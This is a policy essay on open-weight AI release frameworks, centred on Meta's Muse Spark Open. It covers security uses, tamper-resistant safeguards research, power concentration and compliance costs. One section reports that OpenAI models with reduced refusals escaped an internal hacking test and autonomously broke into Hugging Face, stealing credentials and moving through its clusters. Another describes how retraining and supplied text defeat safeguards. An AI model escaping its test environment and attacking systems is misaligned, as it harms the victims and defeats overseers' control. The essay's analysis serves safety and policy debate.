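Scrutiny after release doesn't change Meta's duties before release, so defenders who cite it to answer the charge that Meta's framework is too light are redirecting the criticism. They could use it to justify the framework by arguing that checks after release do the same job as a rule before it. That would be plausible if developers could withdraw a faulty model, but they can't withdraw open weights.

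Outsiders can show that a developer broke a commitment if the commitment is precise enough to test. Anyone with Muse Spark Open and a suitable set of hacking exercises can check whether the model reaches Meta's 75 percent trigger. If it does, Meta's rules required harder tests before release, and outsiders can ask to see the results. Under California's law, the finding could also have legal consequences. Where a framework asks only whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack, two competent testers could disagree indefinitely without either being able to prove a breach. Because light frameworks contain few firm commitments, outside scrutiny works better alongside a stricter framework than as a substitute for one.

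Testers can influence a release only if they see the model beforehand, and the developer usually chooses who does. Irregular, which tested GLM-5.2 after its weights were out, also tested Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes the results, Beam is a capable assistant for familiar kinds of attack, in line with comparable open models, but can't carry out a difficult intrusion alone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the outsiders who evaluated that model before Z.ai published its weights as "vetted security partners". Kimi K3 is a rare exception, because two government institutes assessed it before its weights were due.

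Defenders can reply that developers will want to protect their reputations. A company that knows outsiders will test its model within days, and that customers and governments will read the results, has a reason to test first and fix what it can. This is a serious argument, and the incentive could work without any written duty.

Z.ai offers the most promising case. Outsiders reported on GLM-5.2 in June and July, and Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights in August. This order fits the argument, but according to Axios, Z.ai attributed the delay to GLM-5.3's own skill at hacking, and no public evidence connects the delay to the outsiders' findings. American threats of sanctions on Chinese models are another possible cause. Even if reputation did cause the delay, Z.ai later published the weights under the MIT license, which lets people use them for almost anything.

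Developers can also gain reputation from the behavior that worries critics. Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work. That recommendation would attract security companies for the same reason it would worry a regulator. Z.ai itself published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks.

The transparency index gives modest support to the reputation argument. Meta and four closed developers all scored in the middle of the 2025 ranking, which the index interprets as a sign that these companies want to avoid a low place but have little incentive to compete for a high one. Safety findings also don't seem to matter much to people choosing open models. Lambert expects Muse Spark Open to spread because it performs well enough, and thinks that if anything holds it back, it will be the license. A case in which a developer limited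 or withheld a model and gave outside findings as the reason would be better evidence for the reputation argument.

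## What security work depends on open weights

The July letter argues that defenders need strong models of their own. If so, a rule that keeps a strong model off the public internet mostly hurts the people protecting hospitals, banks and software. Safety researchers similarly argue that some of their work requires access to a model's weights. Both groups have good examples, but many don't involve the newest and most dangerous models, which are the ones a strict framework would hold back.

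### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes a break-in that an autonomous AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processes uploaded data. It then took wider control of the machine, collected credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found that the agent had reached some internal datasets but found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

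After an AI-assisted monitoring system raised the alarm, the security team wanted AI agents to read the whole log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. The team first tried leading commercial models through the providers' hosted services. The requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

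The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. They used the model to reconstruct the timeline, extract the technical traces that reveal an attacker's presence, list the credentials the agent had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The log, which referred to stolen credentials, never left the company's systems.

The case shows that safeguards on a hosted model can lock out a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that running a model on the defender's own machines avoids this. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) observes that GLM-5.2's advantage was control rather than performance. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, agrees that a process for requesting exceptions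 is no substitute for a tested model.

Some coverage claimed more than this. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* credits GLM-5.2 with reining in the attacker, but Hugging Face describes using the model to work out what the attacker had done. The company doesn't say which model runs the monitoring system that caught the intrusion.

The attackers were two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, rather than a criminal using an open model. OpenAI announced this on July 21, as Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. According to Exame, the models had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability for which OpenAI had reduced their refusals. The argument that hosted safeguards hinder only defenders assumes that criminals easily get around them, and this case is no evidence of that.

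Hugging Face's business depends on open models, yet its disclosure says the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further on X, writing that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones".

### Research that needs the weights

Researchers need a model's weights to read and change its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a request. Without the weights, they see only the text the model produces. Access to the activations lets them study how a model represents a dangerous subject and whether a safeguard has removed that knowledge or only hidden it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with letting independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the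 frontier.

Their review sets out 16 unsolved problems in making open models safer. They also checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organization, for any mention of the relevant safeguards.

| Area | Open problems | Example | Families that mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | Can filtering limit skills, such as hacking, that defenders also need? | 6 |
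| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | Can training remove knowledge so that users can't easily restore it? | 0 |
| Tampering tests | 4 | Which modifications should a worst-case test include? | 1 |
| Staged release | 3 | Can users reconstruct the part of a model that the developer keeps private? | 0 |
| Tracing models | 3 | Can a hidden identifying mark survive further training? | 0 |

Only the gpt-oss family had tampering tests. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, so the zeros do not prove that developers neglected safeguards.

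The clearest example of security research that needs a model's weights is testing whether safeguards survive modification. Developers of tamper-resistant training methods often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is a small update to the weights. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Users can also weaken safeguards by deleting parts of a model, merging it with another or compressing it, but researchers have tested these changes much less.

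Two facts weaken this argument for open release. In some of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers did the hostile training through hosted services for fine-tuning closed models, so not all tampering research requires the weights. Much of this research also addresses a problem that open release creates, since the developer of a closed model has to worry about retraining mainly if someone steals the weights. Casper and colleagues add that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles to discourage good-faith testing of their safeguards, so researchers may have the weights without clear permission to test the model.

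### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The most promising result in this field comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject is harder to misuse than one that learns about it and then learns to refuse. The team came mainly from AISI and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models trained on all the text, and others trained on a version without documents related to biological threats. The researchers compiled a list of suspicious terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set. In the final stage of training, a weaker version used a small AI classifier to restore flagged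 documents it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

The team tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. These tests are easy to game. On the original question set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge showed no apparent decline.

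The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid "circuit breaking", another safeguard that scrambles the activations dangerous requests produce.

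An attacker could also get past this protection by supplying the model with relevant text. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might provide. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no safeguard survived an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing power is no obstacle, though O'Brien and colleagues think that getting the data might be. Making the benchmark and its accompanying datasets, which cover harmless material, reportedly cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

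The models were also small and weaker than others of their size, and the team tested only written knowledge. Filtering may not work as well elsewhere. Casper and colleagues note that Wallace's team at OpenAI found it ineffective in gpt-oss. Filtering also seems to do little against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text.

This experiment didn't need anyone to release a frontier model, because downloading a trained model can't show how it would have turned out with different training data. The researchers needed computing power, open datasets and an existing open model (Llama 3.3) to help build the list of terms. They would like to repeat the work with larger models, which would require more computing power or a large developer willing to train filtered versions.

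The study is more useful to critics of light frameworks than to their defenders. It suggests a safeguard that stays in the weights after release, so a strict framework could require filtering for biology and still permit open release. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge that helps an attacker break into a system also helps a defender repair it.

### Access for selected defenders

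In April 2026, Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, to try to give defenders a strong model without giving it to everyone. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first partners.

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

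The total is Anthropic's own count, and the company doesn't report how many of the partners' findings people have checked. It gives more detail about its separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were high or critical. If the same 62 percent held for the partners' 10,000, more than 6,000 serious flaws would remain.

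The program has since added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's announcement. That brings the total to roughly 200, so most hospitals, small software companies and independent researchers are outside it. They benefit when a partner fixes widely used software, but they can't use Mythos to examine their own systems.

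Any security professional may apply to use Anthropic's less powerful public models without some of the usual safeguards. Those models miss the most sophisticated flaws, but companies used one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Applicants still need the company's approval, which can come too late. OpenAI has a similar program for trusted users, and CNA reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the break-in.

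Open weights also leave people out, though less deliberately. Few small firms have the servers to run GLM-5.2. The rest can rent it from a cloud provider, but then their data goes to an outsider and they lose one of the two advantages Hugging Face had. Open weights therefore most benefit organizations that have expensive hardware and skilled staff but haven't been admitted to any vetted program.

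### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders and attackers can download the same open models but need different things from them. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, explains that defenders have to protect every part of a system, while an attacker can choose one. If the best AI becomes expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford to use it everywhere. Cheap open models would lower costs for both defenders and attackers. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that AI gives average criminals an outsized advantage by reducing the skill, money and time they need, but it concedes that nobody knows how much AI will help defenders.

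Much depends on how quickly people can repair what an AI model finds. A flaw is open to attack for roughly this long:

*Days exposed = (days to find the flaw + days to write a fix + days for users to install it) − (defenders' head start + days attackers need to find and exploit it)*

The head start is how long defenders have an equally strong model before attackers get one. A negative result means the defenders finished in time. In the invented example below, defenders take 2 days to find a flaw, users take 30 days to install the fix, and attackers need 4 days.

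| Time to write a fix | No head start | 60 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 days exposed | 0 | 0 |
| 90 days | 118 days exposed | 58 | 0 |

If a developer publishes the weights of the strongest model available, attackers and defenders can start looking for the same flaws at the same time, and fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Delaying publication gives defenders a head start only if they can use the model, or one like it, in the meantime.

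The Glasswing figures suggest that fixes are often slow. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but by May 22 open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the roughly 530 it had reported. The average presumably covers only completed patches, so the true average is probably longer. Anthropic cautions that it had reported many of these flaws recently and may have missed some patches. Still, several maintainers told the company they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down its reports.

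More copies of a model that finds flaws would not relieve this bottleneck, and might add to the many poor AI-generated reports that maintainers already receive. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, as with GLM-5.3's reported Firefox exploits, so defenders also have to get users to install updates faster.

Companies that control their own code and update it quickly gain more from open weights, as do investigators like Hugging Face's, who don't have to wait for anyone else's patch. An attacker gains little from a model that can summarize the log of a past break-in. For this kind of work, open release favors defenders, and the benefit depends more on the model not refusing than on exceptional hacking skill.

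The argument also changes if attackers already have an equally strong model. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers keep capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage". He is right about models that add little to what criminals can already use. But a release that gives criminals a new ability removes any advantage defenders had from getting that ability first.

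### Which benefits need the newest weights

A strict framework would restrict only new models that cross a danger threshold. For example, Hugging Face would still have had GLM-5.2 if Z.ai had later withheld GLM-5.3. The security argument therefore justifies a light framework only where security work needs the newest model's weights.

| Work | Does it need the newest weights? | What else could serve |
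|---|---|---|
| Investigating a break-in on one's own servers | Probably not, if an older model is capable enough | An existing open model |
| Finding flaws in one's own software | A strong model helps, but weights matter only if the code must stay private | Vetted access or public closed models |
| Developing ways to study or protect a model's internals | Usually not | Older open models |
| Testing how well a particular new model resists tampering | Yes | Giving selected testers the weights before release |
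| Studying filtered training data | No | Models trained for the purpose |

The first row includes some guesswork, because GLM-5.2 was only about a month old when Hugging Face used it, and the company doesn't report trying an older open model. As attackers' tools improve, a model that could follow their actions in 2026 may miss things in 2027, so defenders will eventually need newer models. This is a good reason to release stronger models eventually, and it is compatible with delaying the most dangerous ones.

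Vetted access can't always replace the weights. Some companies may not send their logs or code to anyone, and researchers may need to study behavior that appears only in the strongest models. A developer could lend the weights to such people under contract, but it would then choose its own examiners. Casper and colleagues considered technical compromises, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's servers or running it on encrypted data, and found none ready for a frontier model. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and running a model on encrypted data currently works only for models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

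The defense therefore justifies releasing most open models freely, including those that help with defensive security work, but not letting a developer publish a model with new offensive abilities whenever it likes. Meta already promises in its framework to "consider" offering such a model to defenders first. If Meta made this a requirement, with a minimum period and an open application process, the framework would constrain releases and still give many defenders what they need. Defenders whom Meta did not admit would have to wait weeks or months, so anyone defending the light framework should estimate how much harm they would suffer in that time.

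## Does open release spread power?

In the essay Meta published on August 10, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg argues that a model that gives attackers something new might still be worth publishing if withholding it helped a few companies gain lasting control over advanced AI. This is the most ambitious defense of open release, because he accepts that a release can do harm and claims that such concentrated control would be worse.

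### Why concentration might be the greater danger

Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, any single superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) would have to favor some people's values over others'. He thinks no amount of careful design could make it benevolent to everyone, so he looks for safety in competition between many systems. In his main example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to hacking and business, and concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

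People with no interest in Meta's success share the worry. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2026) has campaigned to destroy Meta's business model and called the essay self-serving, but it agreed that open-source AI is vital to keep oligarchs from controlling everything. A commentary from Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, describes concentrated power as a fundamental AI risk that only wider access can reduce and that policy debates often ignore. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a company controlling access to the most advanced models may begin to see itself as their governor. He thinks many leaders of these companies are thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system."

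If each withheld model makes a monopoly on advanced AI slightly more likely, these points support withholding a model only when the danger is grave and well established. A society with many centers of power can usually recover from an attack by repairing the damage, prosecuting the attackers and changing its laws. It might not recover from a monopoly on advanced AI, because the monopolist would control the tools that others need to resist it. A letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August adds that relying on a few closed models is also a technical danger, because each is a single point of failure for everyone who depends on it.

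The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that societies recover from misuse. That is reasonable for most cyberattacks but much less so for an engineered pandemic, and nobody can recall the weights that helped cause one.

### Access is not control

Most of Zuckerberg's essay is about access to AI, which a company can provide without publishing any weights. He promises free versions for billions of people, a personal agent that works for its owner day and night, and an auction for extra computing power. Open release is one item in his closing list of policies, where he says Meta will resume releasing "some open source models."

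Meta launched its personal agent, also called Muse, in September. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), each person gets a private virtual machine, but it runs on Meta's infrastructure. Meta can use the queries people send to its models unless they opt out. A separate Meta system called Sentinel decides whether Muse may carry out an action or must ask the user first. Meta hopes to offer a confidential version, whose workspace it can't see into, before the end of the year.

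Billions of people could use such an agent while Meta kept control of the model, the terms and the price. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that the essay uses "balance of power" 23 times. Most of Meta's own power comes from advertising, which the article's title says the essay never mentions. To justify a high threshold for withholding weights, a defender needs the narrower claim that publishing them transfers power that a hosted service would leave with the company.

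### Four kinds of democratization

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) agree that there are very good reasons to spread influence over AI, since the leading laboratories are unelected and mainly serve themselves and their shareholders. But they distinguish four meanings of "democratizing" AI, and open release helps with some much more than others.

| What people want to spread | What open release contributes | What limits the effect |
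|---|---|---|
| Development of AI | The most of the four: outsiders can examine and modify the model | Few outsiders have the money, chips, data and staff to work at the frontier |
| Use of AI | Developers can adapt the model to needs its maker ignored | Most people need a finished product, not a file of weights |
| Profits from AI | Users owe the developer no fee, and rivals can build competing products | The developer can add outsiders' improvements to its own products |
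| Decisions about AI | The least of the four | The public still has no say in what companies build or publish |

Open release can even strengthen the company behind the model, because outsiders improve software that already fits its products and the company can hire people who know its tools. Seger and colleagues also point out that people can benefit from a system without having access to it. For example, if a drug-discovery system could also design toxins, scientists could run it in a controlled laboratory and the medicines could still go to anyone who needed them.

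Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) are more skeptical in their *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They argue that discussions of "open" AI apply ideas from open-source software that do not fit AI, and that this distracts from the concentration of the industry, which open weights leave in place. In earlier work that Seger and colleagues quote, Widder and others give two reasons for this. Even the most open AI does not give people the resources to build a model from scratch, and developers make many of the most important decisions about a model while building it.

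Kapoor and colleagues, who generally favor openness, think open models can increase competition among companies that build products on them, but probably not among suppliers of computing and specialized chips. They estimate that the computing used to train the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Seger and colleagues put the cost of training new models at $10 million to $100 million in 2023 and cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion.

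Defenders often reply by citing Linux, the free operating system on which many others are built. It became a serious competitor to Windows and macOS although Microsoft and Apple had far more money. Seger and colleagues accept the precedent but caution that AI may not follow it exactly, because volunteers could develop Linux without a data center. The internet is a less encouraging precedent. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes how the largest technology companies benefited from open standards and then built closed services on top of them.

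Defenders can also reply by citing West's own AI Now Institute, which says that "meaningful openness" challenges entrenched power because a few large companies now control access to models, data and tools. The critics therefore see value in openness but doubt that publishing weights, and little else, is enough.

### What Muse Spark Open hands over

Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026. It has 816 billion parameters, but only 42 billion are active at a time, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*. This design reduces the computing needed for each word, but the whole model still has to fit in memory, which takes 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Meta says the model runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips, each with the maximum 512 gigabytes of memory.

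Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026), a Czech report, says that Apple connected four of these machines and got more than 36 tokens a second. That is faster than people read, so it is enough for one person asking questions. But generating 100 million tokens at that speed would take about 32 days, so a company that wanted many agents working at once would need a server. A university department or a small firm could therefore own a working copy of the model, but most households could not.

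Everyone else can rent the model from hosting companies, seven of which, including Baseten, Groq and Together AI, offered access at launch. A customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can move to another and keep the same model, which is impossible with a model that only its developer sells. This transfers power to users, but the license limits how much.

| Model | License | When a business needs the developer's permission |
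|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (2024) | Meta's own | It has more than 700 million monthly users |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | Never |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | It wants to sell access to the model and has revenue above $20 million a year |
| DeepSeek's open models | MIT or similar | Never |

The 700 million threshold in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* affected only a handful of the world's largest companies. The new rule affects far more. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $20 million over twelve months must notify Meta and sign a separate license before selling access to the model or its outputs. A hospital running the model for its own staff would apparently need no agreement, but a host large enough to compete seriously on price probably would, so Meta can influence who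 sells its model at scale and on what terms.

In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to Llama was not Meta's business model. But *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025) describes a court document showing that Meta received a percentage of what some hosts earned from Llama.

Muse Glimmer, the small model from August, gives users much more freedom. Hugging Face (2026) lists it at 30 billion parameters and recommends it for private work on a user's own computer. At one byte per parameter, it just fits on a top consumer graphics card. Its standard Apache 2.0 license has neither the user limit nor the list of forbidden uses that came with Llama. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* explains that these terms cost Meta almost nothing, since it was unlikely to sell much access to a model of that size.

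Meta has therefore attached fewer conditions to its less valuable model. DeepSeek lets anyone sell access to its largest models, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3. The Chinese companies' licenses spread power better than Meta's license for Muse Spark Open. Zuckerberg partly agrees. He opposes restricting foreign open models because he thinks that would centralize AI, though he wants American ones to be the best.

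### Who builds them, who downloads them, and what they do to prices

Companies build nearly all of the capable open models. *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (Stasenko, 2026) lists Llama, Granite, the Mistral models, Qwen and OLMo, of which only OLMo is from a research institute. Stasenko, who runs the AI developer Pleias, argues that open-source AI does not exist in the sense that open-source software does. Volunteers can keep a software project going after its founder leaves. People who depend on Qwen can keep the old weights, but they couldn't stop Alibaba from withholding its newest flagship.

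In 2022, most downloaded models came with some meaningful information about their training data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*. By 2025 the share was below 40 percent, and open-weight models that disclosed little had overtaken those that met basic open-source criteria. Users could run and modify the models they downloaded but knew less about them. The same article says that a repackaged or compressed version can affect what people use as much as a major new model does, so some influence passes to the outsiders who prepare these versions.

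In a survey that Mozilla (2025) cites, half of the organizations used some open-source AI tool, and more than three quarters expected to use more. But the survey counted open-source tools of every kind, so it doesn't show that half of the organizations used an open-weight model, let alone one close to the frontier. Shares of the hosting market would be more useful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all distribute the weights of Muse Spark Open, and if they ran most copies of open models, open release would have moved power from one group of large companies to another.

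Bargaining power is probably the most important thing that strong open models spread. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, calls it "a credible right to exit." A company that could run a good open model itself can refuse a closed provider's price increase, even if it never switches. He argues that open models can provide this bargaining power without matching the best closed ones, which is plausible for ordinary tasks. For harder work, the threat to leave is less credible if the open model performs much worse. His company, Armilla, insures AI systems, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he doesn't sell open models.

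Evidence on prices is limited. Kimi K3's low price doesn't show by itself that American companies lowered theirs in response. In 2026, Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below most rival models. Osmani, a software engineer, quotes a developer who read that low price as a sign that the large laboratories were under pressure from GLM-5.2. But Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* attributes Meta's advantage to advertising revenue, which can subsidize its AI. Wealthy companies that sell closed models can also push prices down, so open weights may be only partly responsible.

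Closed companies also have an advantage that open release doesn't remove. They see how people use their models and train later ones on what they learn. Kapoor and colleagues note that open developers generally don't receive this information. Meta collects it from its own services, including Muse, whether or not it releases its weights.

### Misuse spreads too

Publishing weights gives power to criminals as well as to hospitals and small firms. Zuckerberg replies that police, armies and security teams will have more computing power than criminals, so they will get more from the same models, and will sometimes have better models. This may be true of a national intelligence agency, but it is less likely to be true of a small hospital facing a well-funded ransomware gang.

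The reply also weakens his main argument. If the side with more computing wins when both sides have the same model, then a person running Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers is still far weaker than Meta, Google or a government. Defenders can't use unequal computing to dismiss misuse and then ignore it when they claim that open weights balance power. They could say that people don't need equal computing, just as one competent lawyer is enough to protect someone from a richer opponent who has ten. That is probably right in court, where a judge enforces the rules, but a competent defense may not be enough against hacking because an attacker may need only one flaw.

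Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology. He acknowledges that there are few precedents, suggests controlling physical materials more tightly, and says that if harmful examples begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy." A change at that point could affect only models whose weights Meta had not yet published.

He also wants leading laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that its engineers can protect critical systems early. He accepts that the government might need an advantage in using these models for some period. He thus partly concedes the critics' point that defenders need a head start, though he wants to avoid delaying public releases. His proposal would also give the state early access to the most powerful systems, which is in tension with his warnings about government tyranny.

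The essay's treatment of loss of control is its least convincing part. The essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who has power, when it is also a question of whether people can control these systems at all. Zuckerberg argues that many AI agents with different goals would check one another, as people do in an economy, but he offers no evidence that they would. Agents built on one popular model could instead share its flaws. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that created security risks worldwide because so many computers had chips from the same few designs. They expect open models to reduce this problem because people can customize them,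 but that depends on people actually making them different.

### Counting the spread of power in a release decision

The argument that open release spreads power could justify a light framework if spreading power prevents more harm than the release causes, though it doesn't show that the framework constrains anyone. Defenders rarely compare the two harms. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance over the next decade that a few companies gain lasting control of advanced AI, and that open models together would reduce it to 6 percent. If forty major releases contributed equally, each would lower the chance by 0.1 percentage points. Assuming the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad, a developer should publish a model unless it raises the chance of catastrophic misuse by more than 0.1 points.

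A limit like that could be high or low, depending on estimates that nobody can make precisely. The calculation is still useful because it treats risk and power the same way. A defender who counts only the risk that a release *adds* should also count only the power that it spreads beyond what earlier open models already have. With GLM-5.3 available to everyone, another open model of the same ability adds little risk and spreads little more power. Releases are also unlikely to contribute equally. The strongest open model increases customers' bargaining power the most, but it is also the most likely to give attackers something new. Small models such as Muse Glimmer let many people use and modify AI, and a strict framework would rarely block their release.

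Meta's framework doesn't make this comparison. It doesn't treat concentration of power as an outcome to prevent. Spreading power could count as a benefit of a release, but Meta has no method for weighing benefits. According to Mint, Meta said Muse Spark Open met release criteria derived from its scaling framework. If concern about concentrated power influenced that decision, it did so outside Meta's published rules.

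The argument might justify a light framework's high thresholds, but it can't justify wide discretion, because a company that alone decides whether to publish a dangerous model holds the kind of power that Zuckerberg warns about. Konwinski complained that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make, and the same complaint applies to Meta. Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* that Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence, and Meta has kept its Muse Wonder model closed. So Meta accepts that some models should stay closed, and the dispute is over where to draw the line and who draws it.

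Zuckerberg writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the only person deciding how to deploy superintelligence. He says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release meets them. This would give the board a vote, which the April framework does not. But he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so the directors' independence has limits, and he doesn't say that the criteria will cover concentration of power.

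Seger and colleagues suggest more independent bodies, such as oversight boards that the public helps to choose and citizens' assemblies, whose members are drawn by lot. Meta has already run public deliberations on difficult questions about its own policies, first in several countries and then on a nearly global scale. A similar assembly could decide how much misuse risk people would accept to avoid concentrating control of AI in a few hands, and Meta could write the answer into its framework as a threshold. At present, two Meta executives judge how dangerous a model is, and the public has no say in how much danger is acceptable.

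## Who would bear the cost of a stricter framework?

A law that limited Meta's discretion over releases would also apply to its smaller rivals. Defenders of light frameworks warn that strict rules would entrench the largest companies. This warning combines two problems that need different remedies.

Testing and paperwork cost a small developer about as much as a large one, so they take up a larger share of the small developer's budget. No open-weight developer of any size can monitor every user or withdraw a model once its weights are public, so a rule that requires either amounts to a ban on open release. This lack of control is the stronger argument against a stricter framework, because money can't solve it.

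### Fixed costs

Suppose that complying with a strict framework costs every developer the same amount each year.

| Yearly cost | Share of revenue at a firm earning $200 million | Share of revenue at a firm earning $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | 0.05% |
| $1 million | 0.5% | 0.005% |

The small firm's burden is a hundred times heavier in either row. A law can remove it by exempting firms below a certain revenue.

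Published estimates are closer to the second row. The most detailed is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules than European negotiators were then discussing. It estimated the cost of complying with the toughest draft of the Act's rules for general-purpose models, counting internal tests, an outside evaluation, documentation and quality management.

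| Computing used in training (operations) | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | about €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The developer of the smallest model pays nearly twenty times as much in proportion, so the problem is real, but the amounts are small. The estimates may be too low for open-weight developers, though. The Future Society assumed that every company already had its own team for attacking its models, and added five staff for about three months. It didn't include the cost of retraining the model as an attacker would. OpenAI's test of that kind on gpt-oss assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars, so one such test could cost more than any of the totals above.

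Critics of regulation have produced low figures too. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models how long a developer would need to comply with the original version of New York's frontier AI bill. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee, and 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. This method is weak, and AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". But Rinehart opposed the bill and had no reason to understate the burden. Germany's statistics office estimated that compliance for a "high-risk" AI system would cost about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, though that category covers particular uses of AI, not general models.

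None of these estimates includes the largest possible cost, that of having to withhold a finished model. In the Future Society's smallest case, the developer has €61 million at stake, more than seventy times its compliance cost. If one model in twenty failed the tests and the developer lost the whole investment each time, the expected loss would be about €3 million per model. The actual loss would usually be smaller, because the developer could still sell access to the model as a service. But a strict framework is meant to impose this cost when a model is too dangerous to publish.

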